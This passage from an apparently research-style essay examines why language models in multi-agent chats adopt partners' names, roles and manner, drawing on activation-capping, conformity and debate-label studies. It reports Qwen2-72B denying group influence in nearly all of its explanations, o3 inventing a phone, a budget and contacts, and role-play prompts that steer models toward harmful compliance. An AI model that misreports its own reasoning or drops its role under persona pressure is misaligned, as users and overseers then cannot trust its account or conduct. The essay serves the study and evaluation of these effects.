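Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the default persona as a whole. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a list of 275 roles that included consultant, debugger, bard and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per role, which gave 1,200 answers for each role. The researchers dropped answers in which the model had not taken on the role and averaged the activations for the rest. They also had the models answer the same questions as themselves.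 Then they calculated:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation across the other roles

A model's position along this axis is a single number that shows how Assistant-like its current activity is.

This calculation would produce some direction even if the Assistant were nothing special, so the researchers also used principal component analysis. This method finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and it didn't use any information about which roles were meant to resemble the Assistant. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant was almost at the end of the range, and the direction was similar to the Assistant Axis.

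When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models toward the Assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as people in supportive jobs, such as therapists and consultants. This supports the idea that developers build the Assistant partly out of characters the base model has already learned.

Pushing the trained models away from the Assistant made them give up their default identity more easily. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". After the push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push often produced mystical or theatrical language.

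The axis measures how far a model is from its default, not which character it will become. A displaced default therefore can't explain by itself why a model takes its partner's name, such as "Alex Carter", rather than some other name. That requires another explanation, most obviously character continuation.

### What moves a model, and what holds it in place

Lu and colleagues then followed the three models through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the user had emotional problems or wanted to discuss whether AI is self-aware. The messages that moved them furthest included demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice.

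Other models played the users, so these were shared contexts, although no system prompt told the tested model that its user was another model. The same kinds of conversation caused drift whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The topic of conversation therefore seems to matter more than the partner, but the researchers did not test whether a model took on its partner's identity.

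The latest message mattered most. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Paul's case looks similar, since the latest exchange seemed to matter more than the number of heartbeats.

To hold a model in place, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. Whenever an activation h falls below that minimum, τ, the software moves it back up:

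h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. Suppose the minimum is 4. An activation at 1 gives min(1 − 4, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v, which moves the activation to 4. An activation at 6 gives 0 and stays at 6.

Lu and colleagues set the minimum close to the Assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it with prompts that assign the model a character likely to agree to harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on ability tests.

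Capping did not stop role play. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading. The capped model accepted the role, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. Capping may therefore do more to preserve a model's conduct than its name.

None of the three models was among the most capable available, and the researchers did not test reasoning models. Outside researchers also cannot measure activations in most of the models used in the echoing and debate experiments, because those models are closed.

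### Losing track of who said what

A model could keep the same character and still be wrong about which messages are its own. The best evidence for this speaker confusion is that echoing disappeared when Luo and Laban relabelled the messages from each agent's point of view.

Marks and colleagues point out that if a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known the right temperature. They think many of an assistant's strange errors are of the second kind, where the model is trying to portray the Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well. Mistral's remark about "my self-assessment as Claude" could be an error like this. Mistral may have been speaking as Mistral while getting its own history wrong.

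Speaker confusion also predicts errors that don't involve the model's own identity. The Roundtable transcripts contain some, such as the reviewer model's claim that Kimi had first called itself GPT. The same explanation predicts that a model will sometimes mistake its own words for someone else's. Opus 4.5 did this in the AI Village, although it was reading a web page and had probably lost the relevant context.

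It may be possible to observe this confusion inside a model. Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in a small Llama model that was active when the model correctly recognised its own writing. They could make the model claim or deny that it had written a text by changing the activity along this direction. If a customer agent's activity along such a direction rose while it read the hotel's messages, just before it spoke as the hotel, that would be strong evidence of speaker confusion.

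The Salesforce agents are harder to explain this way, because their software apparently labelled the messages correctly. Having them state their role before they spoke greatly reduced echoing, as we would expect if they had lost track of which side they were on. But character continuation predicts the same improvement, because the role statement put a description of the right character directly before the message. The statement also repeated the agent's assigned persona, which should help if the agent was slipping back to its default.

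### Going along with the group

Developers train assistants on people's judgments of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. A model trained this way might also agree with other models, and might adopt their tone to be polite.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested how far models go along with a group. Eleven models answered 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, first alone and then after six other agents had answered. In one version, all six gave the same wrong answer. The conformity rate is the share of questions that a model got right alone but wrong with the group:

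conformity rate = questions right alone and wrong in the group / questions right alone

The rate was 95.3% for Qwen2-7B, 24.4% for GPT-4o and 9.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. A model can also get a question right once and wrong the next time without influence from others, so the lowest rates may be mostly due to chance.

The models conformed more when the other agents had answered earlier questions correctly before all giving a wrong answer. The average conformity rate for the largest model in each of five families rose from 23.5% to 31.3%. For Llama 3 70B, the rate rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five.

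The highest average, 47.2%, comes from a version in which the other agents answered the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. A model that now got the last question wrong had rejected both the group's answer and the answer it had given alone. Weng and colleagues also call this conformity, but it looks more like distrust. This version did not measure agreement, since a model trained simply to agree would have done well in it.

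The researchers also asked two models to explain answers that had changed under the group's influence. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B denied it in 253 of 260. Qwen's denials come close to identity bleed, because it presented the group's answer as the result of its own reasoning. Still, the researchers were studying the models' answers to questions and did not ask the models who they were.

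Models that conform more do not reliably echo more either. Llama 3.1 8B conformed to a wrong majority more often than GPT-4o (35.3% of the time versus 24.4%) but echoed less in the sales negotiations. The two experiments were very different, so this is only weak evidence that they measure separate tendencies.

It is also unclear how much of this agreeableness comes from reinforcement learning. Weng and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain why some models conform more, but they could not check this because developers publish little about their methods. In the LessWrong discussion of *the void*, one commenter blamed reinforcement learning for models' tendency to flatter. Another replied that studies had found the tendency in models before reinforcement learning and little increase afterwards. A third pointed to a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, which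 OpenAI had more or less attributed to reinforcement learning. If base models already tend to agree, trained agreement is hard to distinguish from character continuation, because agreeable replies are common in the text that models learn from.

### How the explanations fare with the main cases

The Salesforce team concluded that echoing becomes more likely as a conversation gets longer, but Paul's failure rate did not rise with repeated heartbeats. Character continuation can account for both results, because a negotiation adds more of the partner's character with every turn, while a heartbeat adds almost nothing about anyone. The comparison is limited, though, because all ten of Paul's unanchored sessions failed after a single heartbeat, so the failure rate could not rise any further.

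Paul's agents fell back to calling themselves Claude, which is a bigger problem for character continuation. Their history was full of messages written as Paul, which should have implied that Paul would speak next. Character continuation could still account for the result if the remaining system prompt, which was Claude Code's, also implied Claude. The displaced default explains it more simply, since Claude is the identity that training installed. It is less clear that the Assistant Axis would register the change, because Paul and Claude are both helpful assistants and may sit at almost the same point on it.

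The displaced default also fits the finding that customers echoed more often than sellers, if customers that sound like the hotel are slipping back into an assistant's default manner. That default does not explain their use of the hotel's name, which had to come from the conversation.

Explanations that rely only on context have difficulty accounting for differences between models. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were only continuing similar text, they should have echoed at similar rates, but they did not. Marks and colleagues' version allows for such a difference because training changes which character the model expects.

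One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that Claude's character may be more clearly defined than other assistants' because Anthropic trains its models with a written set of principles. This would fit the low partnerward pull on Claude Haiku 4.5, though that is only one model. Greater ability may not be enough to produce a firm character. In a later post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist wrote that assistants' personas seem to be getting less coherent even as the models become more capable, though this is an impression and not a measurement.

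| What crosses over | Explanation that fits best | Case in its favour | Case it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Character continuation, if the model has no name in its prompt | Nimbus used the name of the other bot | Paul's agents called themselves Claude |
| Roles | Displaced default, or speaker confusion if the labels are wrong | Customers echoed more than sellers, and relabelling stopped echoing | A correctly labelled customer spoke for the hotel by name |
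| Manner | Character continuation or trained agreement | Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation | Claude Haiku moved much less than most other models |
| Lore | Character continuation, with help from saved notes | Opus 4.6 copied GLM-5.2's warning into its memory | Opus 4.6 had its own reason to keep the money |

Character continuation and trained agreement both predict that a model will write more like its partner, so most changes in manner fit either explanation. The predictions differ when the partner is unpleasant, because a model trained to please should stay polite, while one that continues the tone of the text should become less agreeable. Grok's partners became less agreeable, as character continuation predicts. Gemini and GPT-4o mini's long exchange of compliments fits either explanation.

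### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test all four explanations with Llama 3.3 70B, because its activations are open and Lu and colleagues have already found its Assistant Axis. The model would play a customer planning a wedding, who hires a consultant in half the conversations and a bard in the other half. For this model, the consultant is one of the roles nearest the Assistant end of the axis, and the bard is one of the furthest.

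The researchers would run each conversation with and without capping. Before every reply, they would copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy who had written a few of the earlier messages. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the question would not appear in the original conversation.

| Explanation | Whom the customer echoes | Effect of capping on echoing | Who wrote the earlier messages? |
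|---|---|---|---|
| Character continuation | Both partners | No clear prediction | Answers correctly |
| Displaced default | Mostly the consultant | More echoing of the consultant, less of the bard | Answers correctly |
| Speaker confusion | Both partners | Little or none | Gets it wrong before a slip |
| Trained agreement | Neither, but it accepts their terms and may copy their tone | Little or none | Answers correctly |

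Testing capping on the consultant's customer would be especially informative. If capping works only as a general safeguard against drift, it should reduce echoing with both partners. But if the customer echoes the consultant because it is returning to its default, capping should increase that echoing by holding the customer near its default.

A second test could help distinguish character continuation from trained agreement as explanations for copied style. One group of models would talk with a partner that writes in a distinctive style. Another group would read the same partner's messages in a transcript of a conversation between strangers. Both groups would then write about an unrelated subject. Both should pick up the style if models continue whatever style they have read, but only the first group should if models copy style because they were trained to agree with their partner.

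## What group chats can show about a model's character

People who watch models talk to each other often form a view of each model's character, meaning the habits it brings from one conversation to the next. If Gemini complains about its computer for a week while Claude keeps working, an observer may conclude that Gemini is gloomy and Claude is diligent. But the evidence comes from a single conversation, in which every message depends on the ones before it.

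Identity bleed undermines inferences about a model's character from its behavior in a group chat. If Gemini sounds gloomy, it may have picked up the gloom from another participant. Once it has complained, the complaint becomes part of its input and makes another more likely, so ten complaints may be hardly better evidence than one. If three models complain, two may only be following the first.

A single chat can show that a behavior is possible. In one transcript, a customer agent welcomed its partner to the Business Center Hotel, which proves that an agent can slip out of its role. We need more evidence to say what a model usually does.

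### How much forty messages are worth

Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that resemble each other. Suppose an observer scores n of Gemini's messages for gloominess and averages the scores. Let σ² be the variance of a single score and ρ the correlation between any two scores from the same chat. The variance of the average is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the scores were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent scores that would give an equally precise average:

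effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 40 messages with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 40 / 20.5, or about 2 independent observations. With a correlation of 0.1, it gives 40 / 4.9, or about 8. Both correlations are assumed for illustration rather than measured in a real chat. The formula treats all pairs of messages as equally similar, although neighbouring messages probably have more in common than distant ones.

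A longer chat hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between messages in the same chat. With a correlation of 0.5, 400 messages count as about 2 independent observations. Separate chats help much more. Ten chats with four messages each contain only 40 messages, but they count as 16 independent observations if the chats have nothing else in common.

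The same calculation applies when several models agree. If three models report the same thing in one chat and the correlation between their reports is 0.5, they count as 1.5 independent reports.

The correction does not remove bias. A hundred fresh chats between Gemini and the same discouraged partner would give a precise estimate of how Gemini behaves with that partner, but not with anyone else.

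### Personality sketches from the AI Village

About five months after the Village opened, Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* described 11 models in light-hearted sketches. In them, the Claude models are earnest and keep working at the task, while OpenAI's are "mildly confused spreadsheet enthusiasts". OpenAI's o3 made up a phone, a budget and a contact list of 93 people, and spent weeks on a master spreadsheet.

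The sketches are based on long shared chats in which, as Tekofsky acknowledges, the agents "mostly prompt each other". Their memory files add to this effect. An agent whose file lists 37 interface errors will attribute its next failed click to another one. If a human explains that the interface works, that explanation is a single line in a context with 37 entries that suggest otherwise.

Gemini's sketch shows how much context can matter. After the organisers closed the chat to outside humans, Gemini came to believe that its machine was failing and it was trapped, and it sent out a plea for help. The organisers gave it a pep talk and explained that its trouble came mostly from failing to click buttons. Gemini then became persistent, and its memory file eventually contained reminders not to lose heart or blame technical faults. Someone who saw only the earlier period would have described Gemini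 very differently from someone who saw only the later one.

GPT-5 had only recently joined when Tekofsky wrote. It began its first goal by creating a spreadsheet, which Tekofsky calls "true to its lineage". OpenAI's training may have given GPT-5 and o3 the same habit. But o3 had already spent weeks on spreadsheets in the group GPT-5 joined, so GPT-5 may have copied the way the group worked.

A model's reputation can also mislead the people watching it. Neither the agents nor the organisers could find a file called the Environment Matrix Sheet, because o3 had forgotten to name it. The organisers assumed that the agents had hallucinated the file, since o3 had invented files before, and the agents thought the organisers were gaslighting them. o3's reputation misled the organisers much as "Pattern 14" later misled the agents.

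This may be the same episode that Kozobarich describes as a search for a hallucinated document. If so, it isn't an example of shared lore, because the agents were right.

The sketches are more convincing where agents in the same room behaved differently, because a shared chat more readily explains why agents become alike than why they differ. At one point, o3 was formatting spreadsheets while Gemini designed an art exhibition and Claude Opus 4 wrote an app. But a shared chat can also produce differences, since an agent that sees another agent keeping the spreadsheet has a reason to do a different job.

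### Three models that reported relief

Architecture of Quiet, a research archive by Matt Lovett, puts Claude, Gemini and GPT into one conversation with a human facilitator to study whether the facilitator's attitude produces the same behaviour in "independent AI model instances". In *The Permission to Be* (2026), a nine-round session, the project reports that all three models "independently converge" on relief when the pressure to perform lifts. Most behaviours in the session's tally have a count of 3, apparently one for each model.

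The models came from different companies, and in *What This Study Resembles*, Lovett suggests that convergence across models "is not an artifact of any single model's training". That may be true, but the models read each other's messages, so their reports were not independent, and they could have agreed because they were in the same conversation.

The next session, *The Weather We Made* (2026), ran for 19 rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Partway through, Lovett gave the models the full transcript of the earlier session, so each then had an example of how a Claude, a Gemini and a GPT had answered similar questions. The session's tally covers 13 kinds of convergent behaviour, with a count of 7 for models identifying their own trained habits and 6 for relief from evaluation.

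The models also influenced each other before they received the transcript. In the second round, Lovett told them that there were no tasks and that nobody was judging them. Claude replied first and said it noticed something like relief. Gemini, replying second, said the fear of getting things wrong had gone. GPT, replying third, said "relief" would only be a metaphor in its case. Only Claude answered without having seen another model's reply to that message, and Lovett's message had made relief an obvious thing to mention.

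In the fourth round, Lovett said he loved that everyone was using the word "shape". Gemini had introduced it as a noun in the first round and GPT had taken it up in the second, while Claude had used it only as a verb. After the praise, GPT devoted much of its next reply to the word. Claude later doubted that it could have reached its own observations alone. The project treats a model's account of itself as data, though weak evidence, and this one suggests that Claude's observations were not independent of the group chat.

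Lovett's own rules would have prevented some of these problems. The *Facilitator Protocol v1.0* (2026) forbids the facilitator from using words such as "arrival" before the models do, praising answers that fit the hypothesis, or suggesting that models are conduits for consciousness. In this session, Lovett opened by asking what it was like to "arrive", praised "shape", and proposed the conduit theory in the eighth round. The protocol also requires a flag on every reply that follows an earlier transcript. In March 2026, Architecture of Quiet labelled the session "Not certified as clean context", so the project recognised at least part of the problem.

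The models responded differently to the conduit theory. Gemini embraced it and compared itself to an antenna, GPT said it could neither confirm nor rule it out, and Claude called the theory attractive and took that as a reason for caution. They answered in that order, and Claude had read both other replies before it wrote its own, so its caution may reflect its character or the fact that it spoke last. To find out which, Lovett would have to repeat the exchange with a different speaking order.

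The transcript may not show exactly what the models wrote. At least four of Gemini's replies begin without a subject, as in "just caught me red-handed, and I'm glad for it", and each would make sense with "Claude" in front. The software may have mistaken the name for a speaker label and deleted it, although the project states that it altered no output. The raw model output would show whether this happened.

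Architecture of Quiet also has sessions with a single model and no facilitator, and none produced a convergent behaviour. But the models were doing technical work, such as documenting a command that deletes a user account, which gave them no occasion to report relief. The project's analysis in *P-Opus-5* (2026) acknowledges that one such session "controls for the wrong territory". A better control would put Lovett's questions to Claude alone.

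Lovett's *Methodology* describes a newer design that gives three models the same seven professional tasks under four conditions, with and without a facilitator and with and without a reassuring introduction. This makes 84 sessions, one for each combination, which is too few to separate the effect of a condition from ordinary variation between runs. For example, Opus wrote about 742 words of documentation without the introduction and 474 with it. The project concluded that removing pressure produced restraint, but another pair of runs might have shown the opposite.

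### A favourite theme that came partly from a shared file

Models can influence each other without talking if they all read the same material. Model Theory, the project in which an Opus instance registered its exhibit under Gemini's name, initially reported that Claude's favourite theme was erosion. But the models in that batch could read the project's files, including CLAUDE.md, which contained design instructions. According to the project, the models had read CLAUDE.md in 91.2% of runs.

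Model Theory's *Sterile Replication* describes a clean rerun with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each session ran in a temporary folder that contained only the prompt, a list of technical constraints and an output folder. The prompt did not name the model. In about half of the 353 completed runs, the model built one exhibit. In the others, it criticised its first attempt, deleted it and started again. The researchers checked every file the models had read and found one violation, in which a GPT session had looked at its own output folder.

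In April 2026, Model Theory added a correction to *An AI Pretended to Be a Different AI*, stating that Claude's default theme was "Drift" and that erosion had been prominent partly because of the shared file. The clean rerun figures below come from the runs with a single attempt.

| What the project measured | Earlier batches | Clean rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's favourite theme or title | Erosion, then "Tidal Memory" | "Drift", in 22 of 60 exhibits |
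| Variety of Claude's titles, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different) | 0.646 | 0.643 |
| One particular near-black background colour | Used by all the models | 31 of 60 Gemini exhibits, none by Claude or GPT |
| Use of Canvas 2D, a basic browser drawing tool | 50.7% | 74.7% |

The background colour is the closest parallel to several models agreeing in a group chat. All the models in the first batch used it, but their agreement was not independent, because the shared file specified the colour. Only Gemini kept using it without the file, so it may be a real habit for Gemini.

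The claim that Claude repeats titles held up much better than the original claim about erosion. GPT and Gemini both scored about 0.91 for variety, while Claude scored far lower, and its score barely changed between batches. Settling on one title and reusing it seems to be a stable part of Claude's character, though the title itself varies with the setting.

Model Theory concludes that such defaults are in the models' weights. The rerun supports this, but every session still used the same basic prompt, and a different one might produce other favourites.

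### Hiding who gave which answer

Researchers can also remove speaker labels from the context. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how these labels affect models that debate the answer to a question. They presented the study at ACL, a major language processing conference, in July 2026.

In the main experiment, five copies of one model answered a question. Each copy then saw its own answer and that of one other copy, and answered again. When the two answers differed, the researchers recorded how often a copy switched to the other's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). They ran these debates both with the usual labels showing each copy which answer was its own, and without them.

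They describe an agent as having a certain amount of belief in each possible answer. Reading an answer adds to the belief in it, by an amount that may depend on who gave it. The gap between conformity and obstinacy then has two parts:

gap = (belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer + weight on peer − weight on self) / total belief after reading

The copies start with the same beliefs, so the difference in belief should average out to zero. Without labels, an agent should also weight both answers equally, so the whole gap should be close to zero. Any gap that appears only with labels therefore measures the effect of knowing who said what.

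The largest effect was in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions. With labels, it switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points. An observer who saw only the labelled debates would have called Qwen a follower, though it showed little of that tendency without labels.

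The researchers tested five models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the labels shifted the model toward its peer's answer. Both exceptions came from Mistral 7B, which favored its own answer slightly more when the labels were present.

Choi and colleagues write that anonymising the answers eliminates the bias, which slightly overstates the result. The gap moved closer to zero in 16 of the 20 combinations. In the other four, the model switched to favouring its own answer, and the gap ended somewhat further from zero than it began. For Llama 3.1 8B on the medical questions, it went from 0.151 to −0.157.

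Removing the labels also improved the debates, with a small drawback. On the medical questions, Qwen 32B became 64.3% less likely to give up a right answer when its peer was wrong, but also 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer when its peer was right.

These results seem to conflict with those of Luo and Laban, who stopped echoing by giving agents clearer labels, but the tasks were different. In a debate about a medical fact, it doesn't matter who gave which answer, whereas a customer has to know which offers came from the hotel. Hiding labels is therefore a useful test of deference but a poor way to keep a model in its role. Choi and colleagues also tested models that were small by current standards and didn't ask them who they were.

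### Controls and what each one rules out

No single control is enough, because each removes a different explanation.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same question to the model alone | Other models caused the behaviour | Whether a long conversation changes it |
| Self-play | A different model caused it | Whether two copies reinforce each other |
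| Changed partners | One particular partner caused it | Influences common to all the partners |
| Several fresh runs with empty memories | A chance event early in one chat set the tone | Anything that every run has in common |
| Rotated speaking order | The model's place in the order caused it | Influence from the messages themselves |
| Swapped speaker labels | The model was reacting to a name | Whether it recognised the partner's style |
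| Hidden speaker labels | It favoured an answer because of who gave it | Whether it has lost track of its own messages |
| Private identity questions | A change of manner was also a change of stated identity | Whether the model acts on its answer |
| Full logs with prompts | A missing prompt, wrong label or altered message caused it | How the model used what it received |

Researchers should ask the private questions in a copy of the conversation, as Li and colleagues did, and should also ask them before the conversation starts.

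Full logs are the obvious place to start, because they take little effort and can make the other tests unnecessary. A log of Nimbus's input might have explained why it called itself m900. Changing partners takes much more effort, because seven models make 21 pairs, and ten runs of each pair on each of 20 topics would take 4,200 conversations.

### Traits that appear only in company

Solo tests also have a weakness, since some traits may appear only when other models are present. In *What do you do there?* (2026), another of Lovett's sessions, selective praise led the three models to compete over which was the most authentically self-aware. Architecture of Quiet lists this kind of competition as one of models' trained habits and reports that it is most visible when several models talk together, so a solo test might miss it or show it only faintly. Lovett could find out which models are prone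 to it by repeating the session many times and praising a different model each time.

A trait that persists with many partners, such as Claude Haiku's low average pull in Ko and Geiping's debates, is much better evidence of a model's character than a trait seen in a single chat.

A model's susceptibility to others is itself part of its character. The following invented figures show how often two models complain about their computers:

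| Partner | Otto's messages with a complaint | Juniper's messages with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
| A cheerful model | 4% | 19% |
| A gloomy model | 40% | 22% |

The full table shows that Juniper complains more by default and that Otto is more suggestible. Someone who saw only the chats with the gloomy model would think that Otto complains more. Both traits are useful to know, though a developer choosing a model for a team might care more about Otto's suggestibility. The group chat can't show that Otto is suggestible unless someone also tests Otto alone or with other partners.

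### Turning the spreadsheet claim into an experiment

Tekofsky's remark that GPT-5's first spreadsheet was "true to its lineage" is a good candidate to turn into a testable claim, because software can count spreadsheets without a judge. The claim would be that when GPT-5 receives a new goal that does not mention spreadsheets, it creates one within its first 40 actions more often than Claude Opus 4.1 does, whoever else is in the chat.

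Researchers would write 100 different goals and give every goal to both models under each condition. Every run would start with an empty memory and a new chat. Each run would count once, regardless of how many spreadsheets the agent made or how large they grew. Using ten goals ten times each would be easier, but runs with the same goal might resemble each other, which would reduce the effective sample size again.

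The conditions would vary the company and the labels. The percentages here are invented:

| Company | GPT-5 runs with a spreadsheet | Opus 4.1 runs with a spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| Three copies of itself | 64% | 22% |
| Three other models that make no spreadsheets | 55% | 17% |
| o3, which is already keeping a master spreadsheet | 69% | 50% |
| The same o3 messages under the name "Gemini" | 68% | 48% |

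With 100 runs in each cell, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. These results would support the claim, since GPT-5 makes more spreadsheets than Opus in every kind of company. They would also show that o3's example clearly affects Opus, while its effect on GPT-5 is too small to be sure of. Changing o3's name makes almost no difference, so Opus would be responding to the messages rather than to o3's reputation.

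If GPT-5 instead made a spreadsheet in 20% of its solo runs and 69% of its runs with o3, the claim about its lineage would look wrong, and the habit would more likely have come from the group. Even a result that supported the claim would apply only to GPT-5. To extend it to OpenAI's models in general, the researchers would have to test several of them against several models from other developers.

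After each run with o3, the researchers would also ask a copy of the agent, "Who started the master spreadsheet?" An agent that names o3 and then makes its own spreadsheet may only have picked up a way of working. If it says it started the master spreadsheet itself, it has adopted part of o3's history as its own.
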